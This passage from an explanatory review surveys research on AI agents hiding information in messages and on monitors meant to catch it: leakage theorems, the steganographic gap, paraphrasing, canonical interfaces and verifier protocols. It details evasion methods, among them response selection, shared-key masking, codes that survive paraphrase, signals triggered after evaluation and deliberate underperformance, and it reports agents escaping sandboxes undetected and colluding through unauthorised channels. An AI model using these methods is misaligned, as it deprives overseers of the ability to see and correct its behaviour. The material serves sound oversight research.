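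Another test measured how often models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off succeeded in 45% of its attempts, 凤凰网科技 reports. Earlier models had stayed below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These figures show agents getting better at avoiding one type of monitor, but they don't measure how many bits an agent could hide in a message.

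### Communication outside the monitored channel

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two agents in separate virtual machines had exchanged information through tiny differences in memory-access times, without a network connection or a shared writable file (Pinheiro, *When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls*, 2026). A limit on the agents' messages would not have covered this exchange. Nor would such a limit have covered the attack that OpenAI agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so they had no need to hide anything in permitted text.

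A capacity figure therefore applies only to the channels included in it. If an overseer limits two agents to one 2-bit message an hour, they can exchange 48 bits a day through that channel. An unnoticed timing channel that carried one bit per second would add 86,400 bits a day.

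## What a monitor can learn from messages and from behaviour

Some of the monitors in the previous section might have caught more with better instructions or a longer memory, but no improvement in how a monitor reads messages can remove every limit. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, prove that a monitor can know exactly how often every message should appear and still be unable to tell whether the messages reveal private data.

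One example is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's device, can read the owner's health records, and passes routine jobs to an agent in the cloud. A monitor on the device reads everything the assistant sends. It has data on how an honest assistant would write, how common each private fact is, and how often each message appears. It has no data on which record the assistant was reading when it wrote a given message, because that would itself disclose the record.

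### Why every coupling remains possible

The leakage from the private facts S to the message Z is the mutual information I(S;Z), which depends on which messages go with which facts. The monitor knows only the separate distributions of S and Z, and usually many joint distributions, called couplings, are consistent with both.

Each coupling also describes a sender that could exist. Dividing the coupling's probability for a fact and a message together by the probability of the fact gives how often this sender would use that message on seeing that fact. Since the monitor cannot rule out any of these senders, the leakage can lie anywhere in the range

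0 ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ H(S) + H(Z) − min H(S,Z)

where the minimum is over all couplings. A sender that ignores the facts leaks nothing, and one that follows a minimum-entropy coupling leaks the maximum. Senders between these extremes can produce every value in between.

In the earlier example of one fair bit and a choice between a common and a rare wording, the leakage could be from 0 to 0.31 bits. The range shrinks to a single value only if the private fact is already certain or the sender has only one possible message.

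Watching the receiver doesn't help a monitor if the receiver always responds to a given message in the same way, or with the same probabilities. The monitor already knows how often the receiver gets each message, and that determines how often it takes each action. To learn more from behaviour, the monitor has to change something, such as the reader or the wording of the message.

### Two senders that route every incident correctly

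Pandey and colleagues show with an exact example that it may not be enough for a monitor to also check that the messages achieve their purpose. A sender reads an incident record and tells a receiver which of 16 equally likely routes the incident should take. The record also contains a private bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the route. Each message consists of the route and one extra bit.

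The honest sender chooses the extra bit by flipping a coin. The other sender copies the private bit into it. Both always name the correct route, and both use each of the 32 possible messages equally often, so H(Z) is 5 bits in both cases. For someone who already knows the record, the honest sender's message still has 1 bit of uncertainty, which gives

I(S;Z) = 5 − 1 = 4 bits

The other sender's message has no uncertainty left, so it reveals 5 − 0 = 5 bits, including the whole private bit. Knowing the correct route for every incident would not help the monitor, because the two senders also produce every combination of route and message equally often.

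In general, let R be the part of the record that the task needs. If the monitor knows the joint distribution of R and Z, it can narrow the leakage to

I(R;Z) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(R;Z) + Σ π(r) G(r)

where π(r) is the probability of route r, and G(r) is the most that a message could reveal about the rest of the record among incidents with that route. In the example, I(R;Z) is 4 bits and every G(r) is 1 bit. The two ends of the range meet only if, for every route, either the rest of the record or the message has just one possible value.

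An honest sender that adds a coin flip to its messages is artificial, but ordinary text contains many choices that the task leaves open, such as which of two equally good phrases to use. Any of these choices could serve as the extra bit.

### A sender that picks among its own responses

Pandey and colleagues ran a similar task with real text on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They wrote 64 incident records, four for each route, two with a private bit of 0 and two with a private bit of 1. The prompt asked for the type of fault, its severity and a short summary, and told the model not to disclose the administrative fields that contained the bit.

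The dishonest sender used the honest model to generate several responses to the same record. A fixed public rule, unrelated to meaning, assigned each response a 0 or a 1, and it sent the first one whose value matched the private bit. If none matched, the sender generated one more and sent that regardless of its value. The sender therefore influenced only which of the honest model's responses to that record went out.

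If each response has an even chance of matching, a sender with k candidates succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−(k+1)). The measured rates were close to this, with the receiver reading the bit correctly 74.4% of the time with one candidate, 96.5% with four, and in all 8,192 test rounds with 16. In the rounds with 16 candidates, 98.60% of the incidents went to the correct route, compared with 98.90% and 98.69% in two runs of the honest sender, so a monitor would not have detected the dishonest sender from its accuracy.

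The table shows how well different monitors distinguished dishonest messages from honest ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance). The last column gives results for a second dishonest sender, described below.

| Monitor | Messages judged together | AUROC, first sender | AUROC, second sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at formatting and structure | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Looks at patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
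| Looks at how improbable the text is | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Knows the selection rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows the selection rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the public rule and the private bits | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three generic monitors did no better than guessing. The monitor given the selection rule did well against the first sender when it could combine 16 messages, with an AUROC of 0.972, but that figure overstates how dependable it was. At the threshold the researchers had set in advance, it caught 36 of 64 dishonest groups and falsely flagged 1 of 64 honest ones. It also had access to the model's exact tokens and their probabilities under all 64 records, which a real monitor might not have.

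This monitor can work only because honest messages reveal something about the private bit. Suppose that 90% of the honest responses containing a certain phrase are to records whose private bit is 1. The public rule assigns 1 to half of the texts with that phrase and 0 to the other half. The dishonest sender mostly keeps the first half and discards the second, so texts in the first half become about 1.8 times as common as in honest messages, and texts in the second about a fifth as common. If the phrase were equally common for both values of the bit, these effects would cancel out and leave nothing to detect.

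In this experiment, 18.8% of honest messages stated at least one administrative value despite the instruction. Pandey and colleagues calculate from the honest messages alone that no monitor could exceed an AUROC of 0.671 on single messages, so the informed monitor's 0.645 was close to the best possible. An assistant that kept the fields out of its text more reliably would therefore improve privacy but make this kind of dishonest sender harder to catch.

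The second dishonest sender removes the trace by picking from responses to any record with the same route, so that each message appears exactly as often as it would from an honest sender. The researchers added this sender after the main experiment and approximated it with the responses they had already generated. The receiver read the bit correctly in 97.7% of rounds, which by Fano's inequality means at least 0.84 bits per message. The informed monitor's performance fell to nearly chance, even with 16 messages.

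Both senders need control of the software that generates and picks the responses, for example because someone has tampered with the assistant. The experiment doesn't show that a model would do this on its own. It also used only one small model on one invented task, though the proofs don't depend on these details.

### What the private records would add

An overseer with a trusted list matching each message to its underlying record can calculate I(S;Z) directly. In the 16-route example, an overseer who sees one message and its private bit can guess with 75% accuracy which of the two senders wrote the message. With ten such pairs, accuracy rises to 99.95%, because a fair coin would match all ten private bits only once in 1,024 attempts. In the experiment, the monitor that knew the private bits perfectly distinguished both dishonest senders from the honest one.

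A sender and receiver who share a key can defeat even this check. Suppose the sender masks the private bit with a fresh shared key bit for each message, as in the earlier one-bit example. If an honest response to each record is equally likely to count as 0 or 1, the dishonest sender's messages have the same distribution as honest ones for every record. The overseer then sees nothing unusual in its list, but the receiver recovers the private bit as often as before. To limit such a sender, the overseer has to restrict which messages can be sent, as a fixed-form interface does (see the next section).

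### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Someone who hides a message usually wants another agent to use it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much more a message helps an agent that may know the code than a similar agent, called the sentinel, that does not. The overseer doesn't need to know what innocent text looks like. This is especially useful for monitoring models' written reasoning, because its normal style varies between models and nobody has a sample known to be free of codes.

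Their starting point is usable information, an idea they extend from work by Xu and colleagues (2020). Suppose an agent has to produce an answer to a question X whose correct answer is Y, and a score u rates each answer it could give. Let V be the set of methods the agent is able to use. The best average score it can reach is

U(Y|X) = max E[u(Y, d(X))], over all methods d in V

If the agent also reads a message Z, its best score becomes U(Y|X,Z). The usable information in the message is the improvement:

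I_V(Z→Y) = U(Y|X,Z) − U(Y|X)

An encrypted answer has high mutual information with the correct answer, but no usable information for an agent that cannot decrypt it. Processing a message can increase its usable information, but cannot increase its mutual information with the answer, because of the data-processing inequality. For example, translating a French message into English makes it more useful to an agent that reads only English, even though the translation adds no information about the answer.

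The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing this by I_receiver gives a normalised gap, the share of the message's value to the receiver that the sentinel cannot get.

For example, in the security-update experiment by Dineen and colleagues, guessing without an update succeeds 25% of the time. Sol's updates raised the success rate to 98.8% for the receiver with its history, a gain of 73.8 percentage points, but only to 26.2% for the same model without the history, a gain of 1.2 points. The gap between the two gains is therefore 72.6 points, and the normalised gap is 0.98.

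The gap is measured in units of the score, here percentage points, not bits. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if a decision depends on it, while a long hidden message irrelevant to the task produces none. An overseer who wants to know how much harm a channel could do may prefer the gap to a bit count. But a small gap on one task doesn't show that the channel carries little information.

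### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues checked that the measure gives sensible results by testing it mostly on codes they already knew existed. In several tests, one model was both sender and receiver, writing reasoning that it later used to answer a question.

In the simplest test, the receiver saw the original reasoning for maths and science questions, and the sentinel saw a copy with some words scrambled by a simple letter-substitution cipher. When the sentinel was the same model as the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were scrambled to 1 when all of them were.

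The second test used models that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to track coin flips with code words in place of "heads" and "tails". One model used two code words, another used four, and a third used none.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
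| No code words | No code words | 0.01 |

In both the second and third rows, there are two words the sentinel has not learned, but the gaps are very different. Having learned half of the code probably helped the sentinel work out the rest. The number of unfamiliar words is therefore a poor guide to what the sentinel can read, so an overseer has to measure that directly.

A sentinel can also break a code by reasoning for longer. As the researchers raised the limit on how long sentinels could reason about the coin-flip texts, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often stated what each code word meant.

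In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning written in a cipher. The model had to write programs with a backdoor triggered by a secret input, and the overseer had to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap grew with the amount of training for every sentinel they tried. It was larger for sentinels based on GPT-5 than for those based on GPT-4.1, so the newer model was worse at decoding the reasoning here. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4.1 sentinels may have found the cipher easier because they came from the same model family as the model using it, or that GPT-5 may have stricter guardrails.

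The measure excludes, by design, signals that anyone can read. In one test, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without naming their nationality. Nationality fully determined the correct decision in the data. Both the trained model and an untrained sentinel could predict the decision from the summaries with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The summaries were therefore not steganographic by this definition, but they would still be a problem for an overseer who wanted decisions not to depend on nationality.

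### What paraphrasing removes

If a code depends on wording, paraphrasing a message should destroy the code but preserve the meaning, and some developers use this to test for codes. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic did so when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers paraphrased the model's written reasoning, trained one copy of an earlier version of the model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and compared them. If the copy trained on paraphrases does just as well, the original wording probably contained no useful code.

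Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing removes codes. They trained a model to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six ways, and to decide applications from those summaries. An agent that doesn't know the nationality can get about 70% of the decisions right, while the trained model got them all right. The researchers then paraphrased the summaries using light or aggressive instructions. The gaps in the table are differences in accuracy between the trained model and the sentinel.

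| What carries the code | Gap before rewriting | After light rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| Active or passive voice | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Invented categories of risk | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

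Light rewriting fully removed only the code that used active and passive sentences. Aggressive rewriting greatly weakened all four codes based on form or wording. The negative gaps are there because the trained model kept relying on its code after the rewriting had scrambled it, and so did worse than a sentinel that just read the finances.

Neither version had much effect on the last two codes, because they are part of what the summary claims about the applicant, and a paraphraser that keeps those claims also keeps the codes.

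Aggressive rewriting also damaged the content. A model that compared 600 originals with their rewritten versions flagged changes to important information in 16% of cases, compared with 3% for light rewriting. In one summary, the rewriting turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses.

So the two-copy test is hard to interpret whatever the result. Equal performance could mean that there was no code or that the code survived the rewriting. Worse performance after rewriting could mean that the paraphraser removed a code or that it damaged the facts. The researchers planted simple codes in a single kind of document, and codes that arise by themselves may be more fragile. But paraphrasers that fail to remove a code as crude as capital letters in headings can't reliably show that a model uses no codes.

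Training a paraphraser to shrink the gap gave a more promising result. Anwar and colleagues rewarded it for helping the sentinel with the coin-flip texts and penalised it whenever the receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden content readable, so the receiver lost almost nothing. An overseer could then read the hidden content as well as detect it. But to train such a paraphraser, the overseer needs a receiver that still responds to the code.

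### How the sentinel and the task can distort the gap

A gap can appear even when nobody has hidden anything, because the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the message is the correct answer, 0 or 1, plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. A receiver that answers 1 whenever the message is above ½ is right 69% of the time. A sentinel that can only answer 1 is right half the time, which leaves a gap of 19 percentage points.

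Something similar happened in the paraphrasing experiment. With the code in the headings, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time, though it should have been able to reach 70% from the finances alone. The summaries were in an unfamiliar style, and the sentinel had defaulted to approving nearly everyone. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. The gap fell from 0.52 to about 0.35, so the sentinel's confusion had caused roughly a third of it.

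The gap can also be too low. In the test with summaries that differed in tone, the receiver and the sentinel both reached 88% accuracy with the summary, but the sentinel was less accurate without it, so it gained about twice as much. The normalised gap was therefore −1.00, although the two models read the summaries equally well. With a weak sentinel, an effect like this could cancel out the gap produced by a real code.

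A sentinel that resembles the receiver too closely can make the gap too small. Copies of Sol, for example, already agreed on what the weather messages in Dineen and colleagues' games stood for. With another copy of Sol as the sentinel, the gap for those messages would be close to zero, even if no human reader could tell what they meant. Overseers can address this by comparing several sentinels. If the gap persists with sentinels that are at least as able as the receiver, a difference in ability becomes a less likely explanation. For overseers who mainly want to know whether people can follow a model's reasoning, Anwar and colleagues suggest using humans as the sentinel, or a model that approximates what humans understand.

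The choice of task matters just as much. The letter cipher from the first test leaves digits unchanged. When the researchers applied it to maths reasoning without first writing the numbers as words, the sentinel could usually still find the answer, and the gap stayed near zero. They also asked whether the same texts mentioned being under evaluation. That information was in the words, and the gap rose steeply as the cipher scrambled more of them.

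Two theorems show that the problem cannot be eliminated entirely. The first concerns a fact that is missing from the test. Suppose the receiver must choose 0 or 1, and the hidden message encodes only whether the right choice matches a signal W that will appear after deployment. During a test without W, even the receiver can't use the message, so the gap is zero. Once W appears, the receiver can work out the right choice. W could be as simple as a sign that the agent is no longer being evaluated.

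The second theorem states that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces a gap on another task but on none of those listed. Each added task can only reduce the set of messages that go undetected, and an overseer can choose tasks that match the harms they most fear. A message whose effects appear only after the test ends would still go undetected.

Finally, the receiver could deliberately do badly on the overseer's task. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in ordinary tests of ability, because ignoring the message altogether would look suspicious and the receiver would have to match the performance of a sentinel it may not know. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test it against a receiver trying to deceive them.

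### Testing whether the partner responds to the wording

The steganographic gap measures what an agent can get out of a message when asked to, but not whether the agent uses the message in its real work. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests for such use by rewording a message and checking whether the suspected partner then acts differently.

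For each logged message, the overseer replays the partner's prompt several times with the original wording and several times with a paraphrase. The size of the response is the total variation distance between the two sets of actions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the partner keeps its price 90% of the time after the original and 30% of the time after the paraphrase, and otherwise lowers it, the distance is 0.6. The overseer does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the same role and the same public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes. The result of the test is

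difference = average distance for the partner − average distance for the outsider

after subtracting the variation that each agent shows when the message stays the same.

Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all run by a DeepSeek model. A script wrote one seller's messages, which were short remarks about the market. In some markets, a second seller was privately told that the first letter of each remark meant either "keep your price" or "lower it". There were ten markets of each kind, and each row of the table covers 40 replayed turns. The last two rows come from the same ten markets. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read all the sellers' messages and judged whether the market contained collusion.

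| Market | Partner-outsider difference (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the message monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared profits, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared profits, openly stated plans | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated plan that agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
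| Code, with a stated plan that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The difference was large in markets with a code and close to zero in the others. The message monitor flagged fewer of the markets with only a code than of the markets without any collusion. This was partly because the unscripted sellers openly discussed minimum prices, which gave the monitor some reason for its alarms, but it never identified the colluding pair. When it read only the scripted seller's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets.

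In the control, where plans were stated openly, the outsider reacted slightly to the content of the messages, but the difference between partner and outsider did not rise. A small difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the outsider ignores all messages.

These were favourable conditions for the test. The researcher chose a code that paraphrasing was almost certain to destroy, told the partner to follow it, and scripted the speaker. The colluders had no information about the test. The test would miss the two loan-summary codes based on content, because a good paraphrase preserves them, whereas the steganographic gap detected both. It also cannot detect sellers who keep prices high only because they share profits. If a convention comes from the model's training, the outsider shares it and the difference shrinks, just as the steganographic gap shrinks when the sentinel is too similar.

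One advantage of the partner-outsider test for attributing blame is that a large difference shows that the partner's behaviour depends on the wording. A positive steganographic gap doesn't show this, because it can occur when a sender put a code into its messages that no partner acted on.

### Testing the model instead of the message

All these methods examine particular messages. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, by Shiromani and three co-authors (December 2026), addresses the prior question of whether a given model is capable of steganographic reasoning at all. Transfer learning is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Evidence that a model lacks the capability would give overseers more reason to trust its written reasoning. If the model seems to have it, they would still need a test such as the steganographic gap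 to judge whether a particular text contains a code.

### What each method needs from the overseer

| Method | What the overseer needs | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Checking message frequencies, as analysed by Pandey and colleagues | The exact distribution of honest messages and, to detect selection, the suspected rule and many messages | A sender that reproduces the honest distribution |
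| Pairing messages with private facts | A trusted record of the facts behind each message | A sender that shares a key with the receiver |
| Steganographic gap | Messages to replay, a safe place to test the receiver, a task with known answers, and a comparable sentinel | Information that the task does not use, delayed effects, and a receiver that underperforms on purpose |
| Partner-outsider test | Complete logs of prompts, access to the partner's model, and a reliable paraphraser | Codes based on content, and conventions that the outsider shares |

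The requirement for known answers can be hard to meet outside a test. If an overseer wants to know whether messages reveal a diagnosis, the task used to measure the steganographic gap is guessing the diagnosis, and scoring those guesses requires the true diagnosis for each message. Pandey and colleagues' monitor lacks this same pairing of facts and messages. A developer can easily supply it in a test with invented patients, but on live traffic someone would have to read the real health records.

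The partner-outsider test doesn't require correct answers, so an overseer could run it on logs from ordinary use. But the logs must include the partner's private instructions and notes, because the overseer has to keep this material in the partner's prompt and remove it from the outsider's. When the two agents belong to different companies, as in the security-update experiment, one company's overseer will often have neither the logs nor access to the other company's model.

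## Monitors that restrict or rewrite the message

An overseer who can't tell whether messages carry hidden information can still reduce the amount they carry by giving the sender fewer choices. Paraphrasing removes the sender's choice of words. Canonical forms also remove any content the receiver doesn't need, and stricter protocols fix the metadata, the tool calls and which of several equally good plans to use. Images, sound and lists of numbers have no wording to paraphrase, so the overseer has to round them, filter them or add noise.

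### Paraphrasing

A paraphrasing monitor has a second model rewrite each message before the recipient sees it. Early tests were encouraging. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) hid random bit strings in models' answers to questions, had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the answers, and checked whether a decoder could still read the strings. GPT-4 wrote the answers in most of the tests. They used the weaker model as the paraphraser because a model able to read a hidden message might also pass it on.

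They tried six hiding methods on general questions and maths problems. They used Fano's inequality to estimate the capacity from how often the decoder recovered a string exactly. By this measure, a 30-bit string that the decoder recovers from one answer in 20 counts as 1.2 bits per answer.

After paraphrasing, almost every method got fewer than 2 bits per answer through, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. For comparison, Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the general questions had an average entropy of 783 bits. The two methods that got more than 1 bit through also damaged the answers most. The most reliable paraphraser received both the question and the answer and kept only what was relevant.

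Paraphrasing preserved almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo on the maths problems, but lowered the quality score on the general questions by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that it added 5% to the price of GPT-4's answers and 50% to the delay, at 2023 prices and speeds. They expected it to do more harm where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

A payload can also survive because it looks like content to the paraphraser, such as an unfamiliar abbreviation. If the paraphraser and the decoder each independently detect an n-bit payload with probability q, the payload gets through when only the decoder detects it, which averages about nq(1−q) bits. For 30 bits and q = ½, that is 7.5 bits per answer. Penalising suspicious-looking answers helped, but a sender that avoided such answers still got about 2 bits through.

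Even a few bits can be useful to a model. In a separate test, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to begin its answer with one of 18 stock sentences, chosen according to an intermediate result. The choice of sentence carries at most 4.2 bits. When it began this way, the model gave the answer that matched the user's politics 80% of the time, up from 54% when it answered directly.

### What perfect paraphrasing would leave

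A perfect paraphraser would still leave the sender a choice of what to say. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, proved that the capacity left after ideal paraphrasing is at most the entropy of the meaning. The data-processing inequality shows why. If M is the payload, G the meaning of the sender's text, and X′ a paraphrase written from the meaning alone, then

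I(M;X′) ≤ I(M;G) ≤ H(G)

Suppose an agent reports four finished jobs and may list them in any order. There are 24 orders, so a paraphraser that preserves the order lets up to 4.6 bits through.

The paraphraser could shuffle the jobs, but it would have to determine whether their order matters. Motwani and colleagues point out that the order may depend on events the monitor cannot observe, and that changing the meaning of messages can leave agents with conflicting records of what they agreed. Paraphrasing also delays every message.

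Later work suggests that ordinary paraphrasing is a weaker defense than it seemed. Slight rewording destroys the hidden information in many older schemes, but *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) presents schemes designed to survive it. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) studied information carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning steps. Across four model families and two kinds of problem, this information survived a strong paraphraser better than information carried by keywords, and the reasoning stayed just as useful. A paraphraser designed with knowledge of the strategy blocked much of the hidden information.

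These findings fit the loan-summary tests by Anwar and colleagues, in which codes based on content survived even aggressive rewriting. The same weakness may explain why rewriting the security updates in Dineen and colleagues' experiment weakened the channel without reliably closing it. The sender could still choose which accurate points to include. Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte was measured for six methods against 2023 paraphrasers, so an overseer should not use it as an upper limit.

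Roger and Greenblatt anticipated part of the problem, noting that a weak paraphraser may be unable to replace an unusual example with a better one, or to tell whether two lines of code can safely be swapped. They suggested penalising answers that depart from the standard choice, such as the first example in the relevant Wikipedia article. If every choice has a standard option and the sender must take it, the message is in canonical form.

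### Canonical forms

Pandey and colleagues also tested a canonical interface in their incident-routing experiment. A simple program read each message's fault type and severity, then replaced the message with one of 16 standard texts, one per route. If it found no valid route, it sent REJECT. The receiver could see only 17 different messages, so any sender was limited to log₂ 17 (about 4.09) bits per message.

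Most of that is the route itself, which the receiver is supposed to learn. What matters is how much the standard text could reveal about the private part of the record. Let R be the correct route, C the text that gets through, and e the fraction of incidents in which C is not the right text for R. Someone who knows R can be uncertain about C in only two ways. They may not know whether it is wrong, which accounts for at most

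h₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e)

bits. If it is wrong, they may not know which of the other K−1 texts it is. That accounts for at most log₂(K−1) bits, but only a fraction e of the time. Altogether,

H(C|R) ≤ h₂(e) + e log₂(K−1)

A text cannot carry more information about a private bit B than its remaining uncertainty, so I(B;C|R) has the same limit. In the experiment, 115 of 8,192 incidents went wrong, so e was 0.014. With K = 17, the limit is 0.107 + 0.056, or about 0.16 bits per message.

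### A tighter limit for one private bit

The bound of 0.16 bits is loose because it allows each error to carry information unrelated to B. A tighter bound is possible if B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route.

The sender's best strategy on any one route is to make errors only when B has a particular value, say 1. A wrong text then reveals that B is 1. A correct text makes 1 slightly less likely than 0, with probability (½−e)/(1−e), or 0.493 when e is 0.014. The information that gets through is

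f(e) = 1 − (1−e) h₂((½−e)/(1−e))

This is 0 when e is 0 and 1 bit when e is ½. Between those points the curve bends below the straight line that joins them, which is 2e. Above ½, the bound of 2e holds automatically, since one bit can never reveal more than 1 bit. Some routes may have more errors than others, but averaging the straight line over all routes still gives

I(B;C|R) ≤ 2e

For e = 0.014, the 2e bound is 0.028 bits. If the errors are spread evenly over the routes, f(e) gives a tighter limit of 0.014 bits. Pandey and colleagues allow for the limited number of test rounds and put the 2e bound at no more than 0.033 bits with 95% confidence.

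The bound also holds if the sender and receiver share a key. The key is independent of the private records, so B is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 once the key is fixed. For each key value, the sender behaves like a sender without a key, with an error rate that may depend on that value, and the leak is at most twice that error rate. Averaging over all keys gives the bound 2e again.

A key normally helps by disguising the sender's choice among several acceptable messages. Here each route has only one acceptable message, so the sender has no choice to disguise unless it sends incidents to the wrong place.

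### What canonical forms cost

In Pandey and colleagues' tests, the interface cut the dishonest sender's success rate from 100% to 49.95%, no better than guessing. The receiver made the same decision, right or wrong, with the standard text as with the original message in all 57,344 comparisons, so the dishonest sender's routing accuracy stayed at 98.60%.

The 16 fixed texts leave out the short summary of each incident. A receiver cannot work with them if it needs to know what happened or has to handle a kind of incident that is not on the list. Pandey and colleagues' result does not cover receivers that need free text. This loss may be acceptable for a narrow channel. Using hard concept labels involves the same trade-off, because they discard the detail in a score.

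The bound also depends on the error rate, which the sender influences. A sender that misroutes 10% of incidents could leak up to 0.2 bits per message. To detect this, the overseer needs to know the correct route for at least a sample of incidents. The interface also doesn't control when messages arrive. And if the correct route depends on a private fact, an honest message will reveal that fact.

### Checking a message before it counts

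Agents that use tools send more than text. They may be able to choose the order of data fields, the form of a tool's arguments, or which of several plans to follow. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) describes a protocol that covers these choices too.

The agent first reduces the information it may pass on to a small structured object. A fixed program then turns that object into the message. A separate program, the verifier, admits the message only if all of these conditions hold:

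- The message refers to the current version of the rules.
- It uses the public random numbers assigned to that turn.
- It follows correctly from the messages already admitted.
- The structured object has a permitted form.
- The metadata, numbers, tool calls and recorded actions are in canonical form.
- A cryptographic proof or a hardware certificate confirms that the parts belong together.

If any check fails, the verifier rejects the message before another agent can act on it. The public random numbers are meant to stop a sender from regenerating a message until a random choice happens to suit it, as Pandey and colleagues' dishonest sender did. Taking away the sender's source of randomness would not be enough, because Motwani and colleagues prove that a suitable network can compute random-looking numbers from its own inputs.

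### The leak as a sum

Tailor's upper bound adds up what could get past these checks. Let S be the secret, T the full record of admitted messages, A the permitted information together with the public random numbers, and Zₜ the structured object at turn t. Then

I(S;T|A) ≤ Σ I(S;Zₜ|A, earlier messages) + Σ Lₜ

Lₜ is an allowance for everything the checks do not fix at that turn. It is the sum of separate allowances for timing, tool use, how text is split into tokens, and actions in the outside environment.

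The proof first splits the information in the whole record into the information added at each turn. Each admitted message depends only on public information, the structured object and any choices the checks left open, so by the data-processing inequality it can reveal no more about the secret than these three do together. If the object leaks at most 0.1 bits per turn and the overseer allows another 0.3 bits per turn for everything else, ten turns can leak at most 4 bits.

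The overseer has to supply the allowances, though, and the theorem assumes they are large enough. If message timing leaks more than the overseer declared, the total is wrong. The formula is still useful because the overseer has to list the open channels and set an allowance for each to apply it.

Tailor also gives a lower bound. If M different plans satisfy the rules and the sender is free to choose among them, the sender can let the secret determine the choice, which passes log₂ M bits per turn. With eight acceptable plans, that is 3 bits. No check on the form of the message can prevent this, because every plan is valid.

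A fixed rule for breaking ties can keep the sender from choosing among acceptable plans. For example, the public random number for that turn could pick a plan from a numbered list. Everyone could then work out the correct plan in advance, and the verifier could reject any other. But a sender that decides which plans go on the list could still steer the result by leaving some out. The rule can also choose a plan that is worse in some way the list doesn't record.

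### How well the checks worked

Tailor measured leakage by training decoders to guess the secret from the admitted messages. A decoder's advantage is how much more often it is right than someone who always guesses the most likely secret. In tightly controlled tests, the advantage was zero, the estimated leakage was at most 0.0636 bits, and the utility score never fell below 0.886.

The results were worse with open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a wider range of tasks. The lowest utility score was 0.434. The decoder's advantage averaged 2 percentage points for summarisation, but 35 points for both planning and negotiation. The log₂ M argument predicts this difference, since planning and negotiation tasks usually have several acceptable solutions.

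Tailor also searched for better signalling strategies. The decoder's advantage stayed at or below 5 points, yet the worst-case leakage estimate was 2.585 bits, equivalent to a free choice among six options. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Tailor treats a low measured advantage as evidence of low leakage, not proof.

The following results are for simpler designs, again with open models:

| Design | Utility score | Decoder's advantage (percentage points) | Tasks completed exactly |
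|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message format only | 0.900 | 0.0 | 83.3% |
| Deterministic gate | 0.806 | 0.0 | 68.8% |
| Cleaned-up text | 0.800 | 18.1 | 74.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.704 | 24.1 | 59.7% |
| Unrestricted messages | 0.705 | 31.5 | 62.5% |
| Unrestricted messages with an audit | 0.705 | 31.5 | 62.5% |

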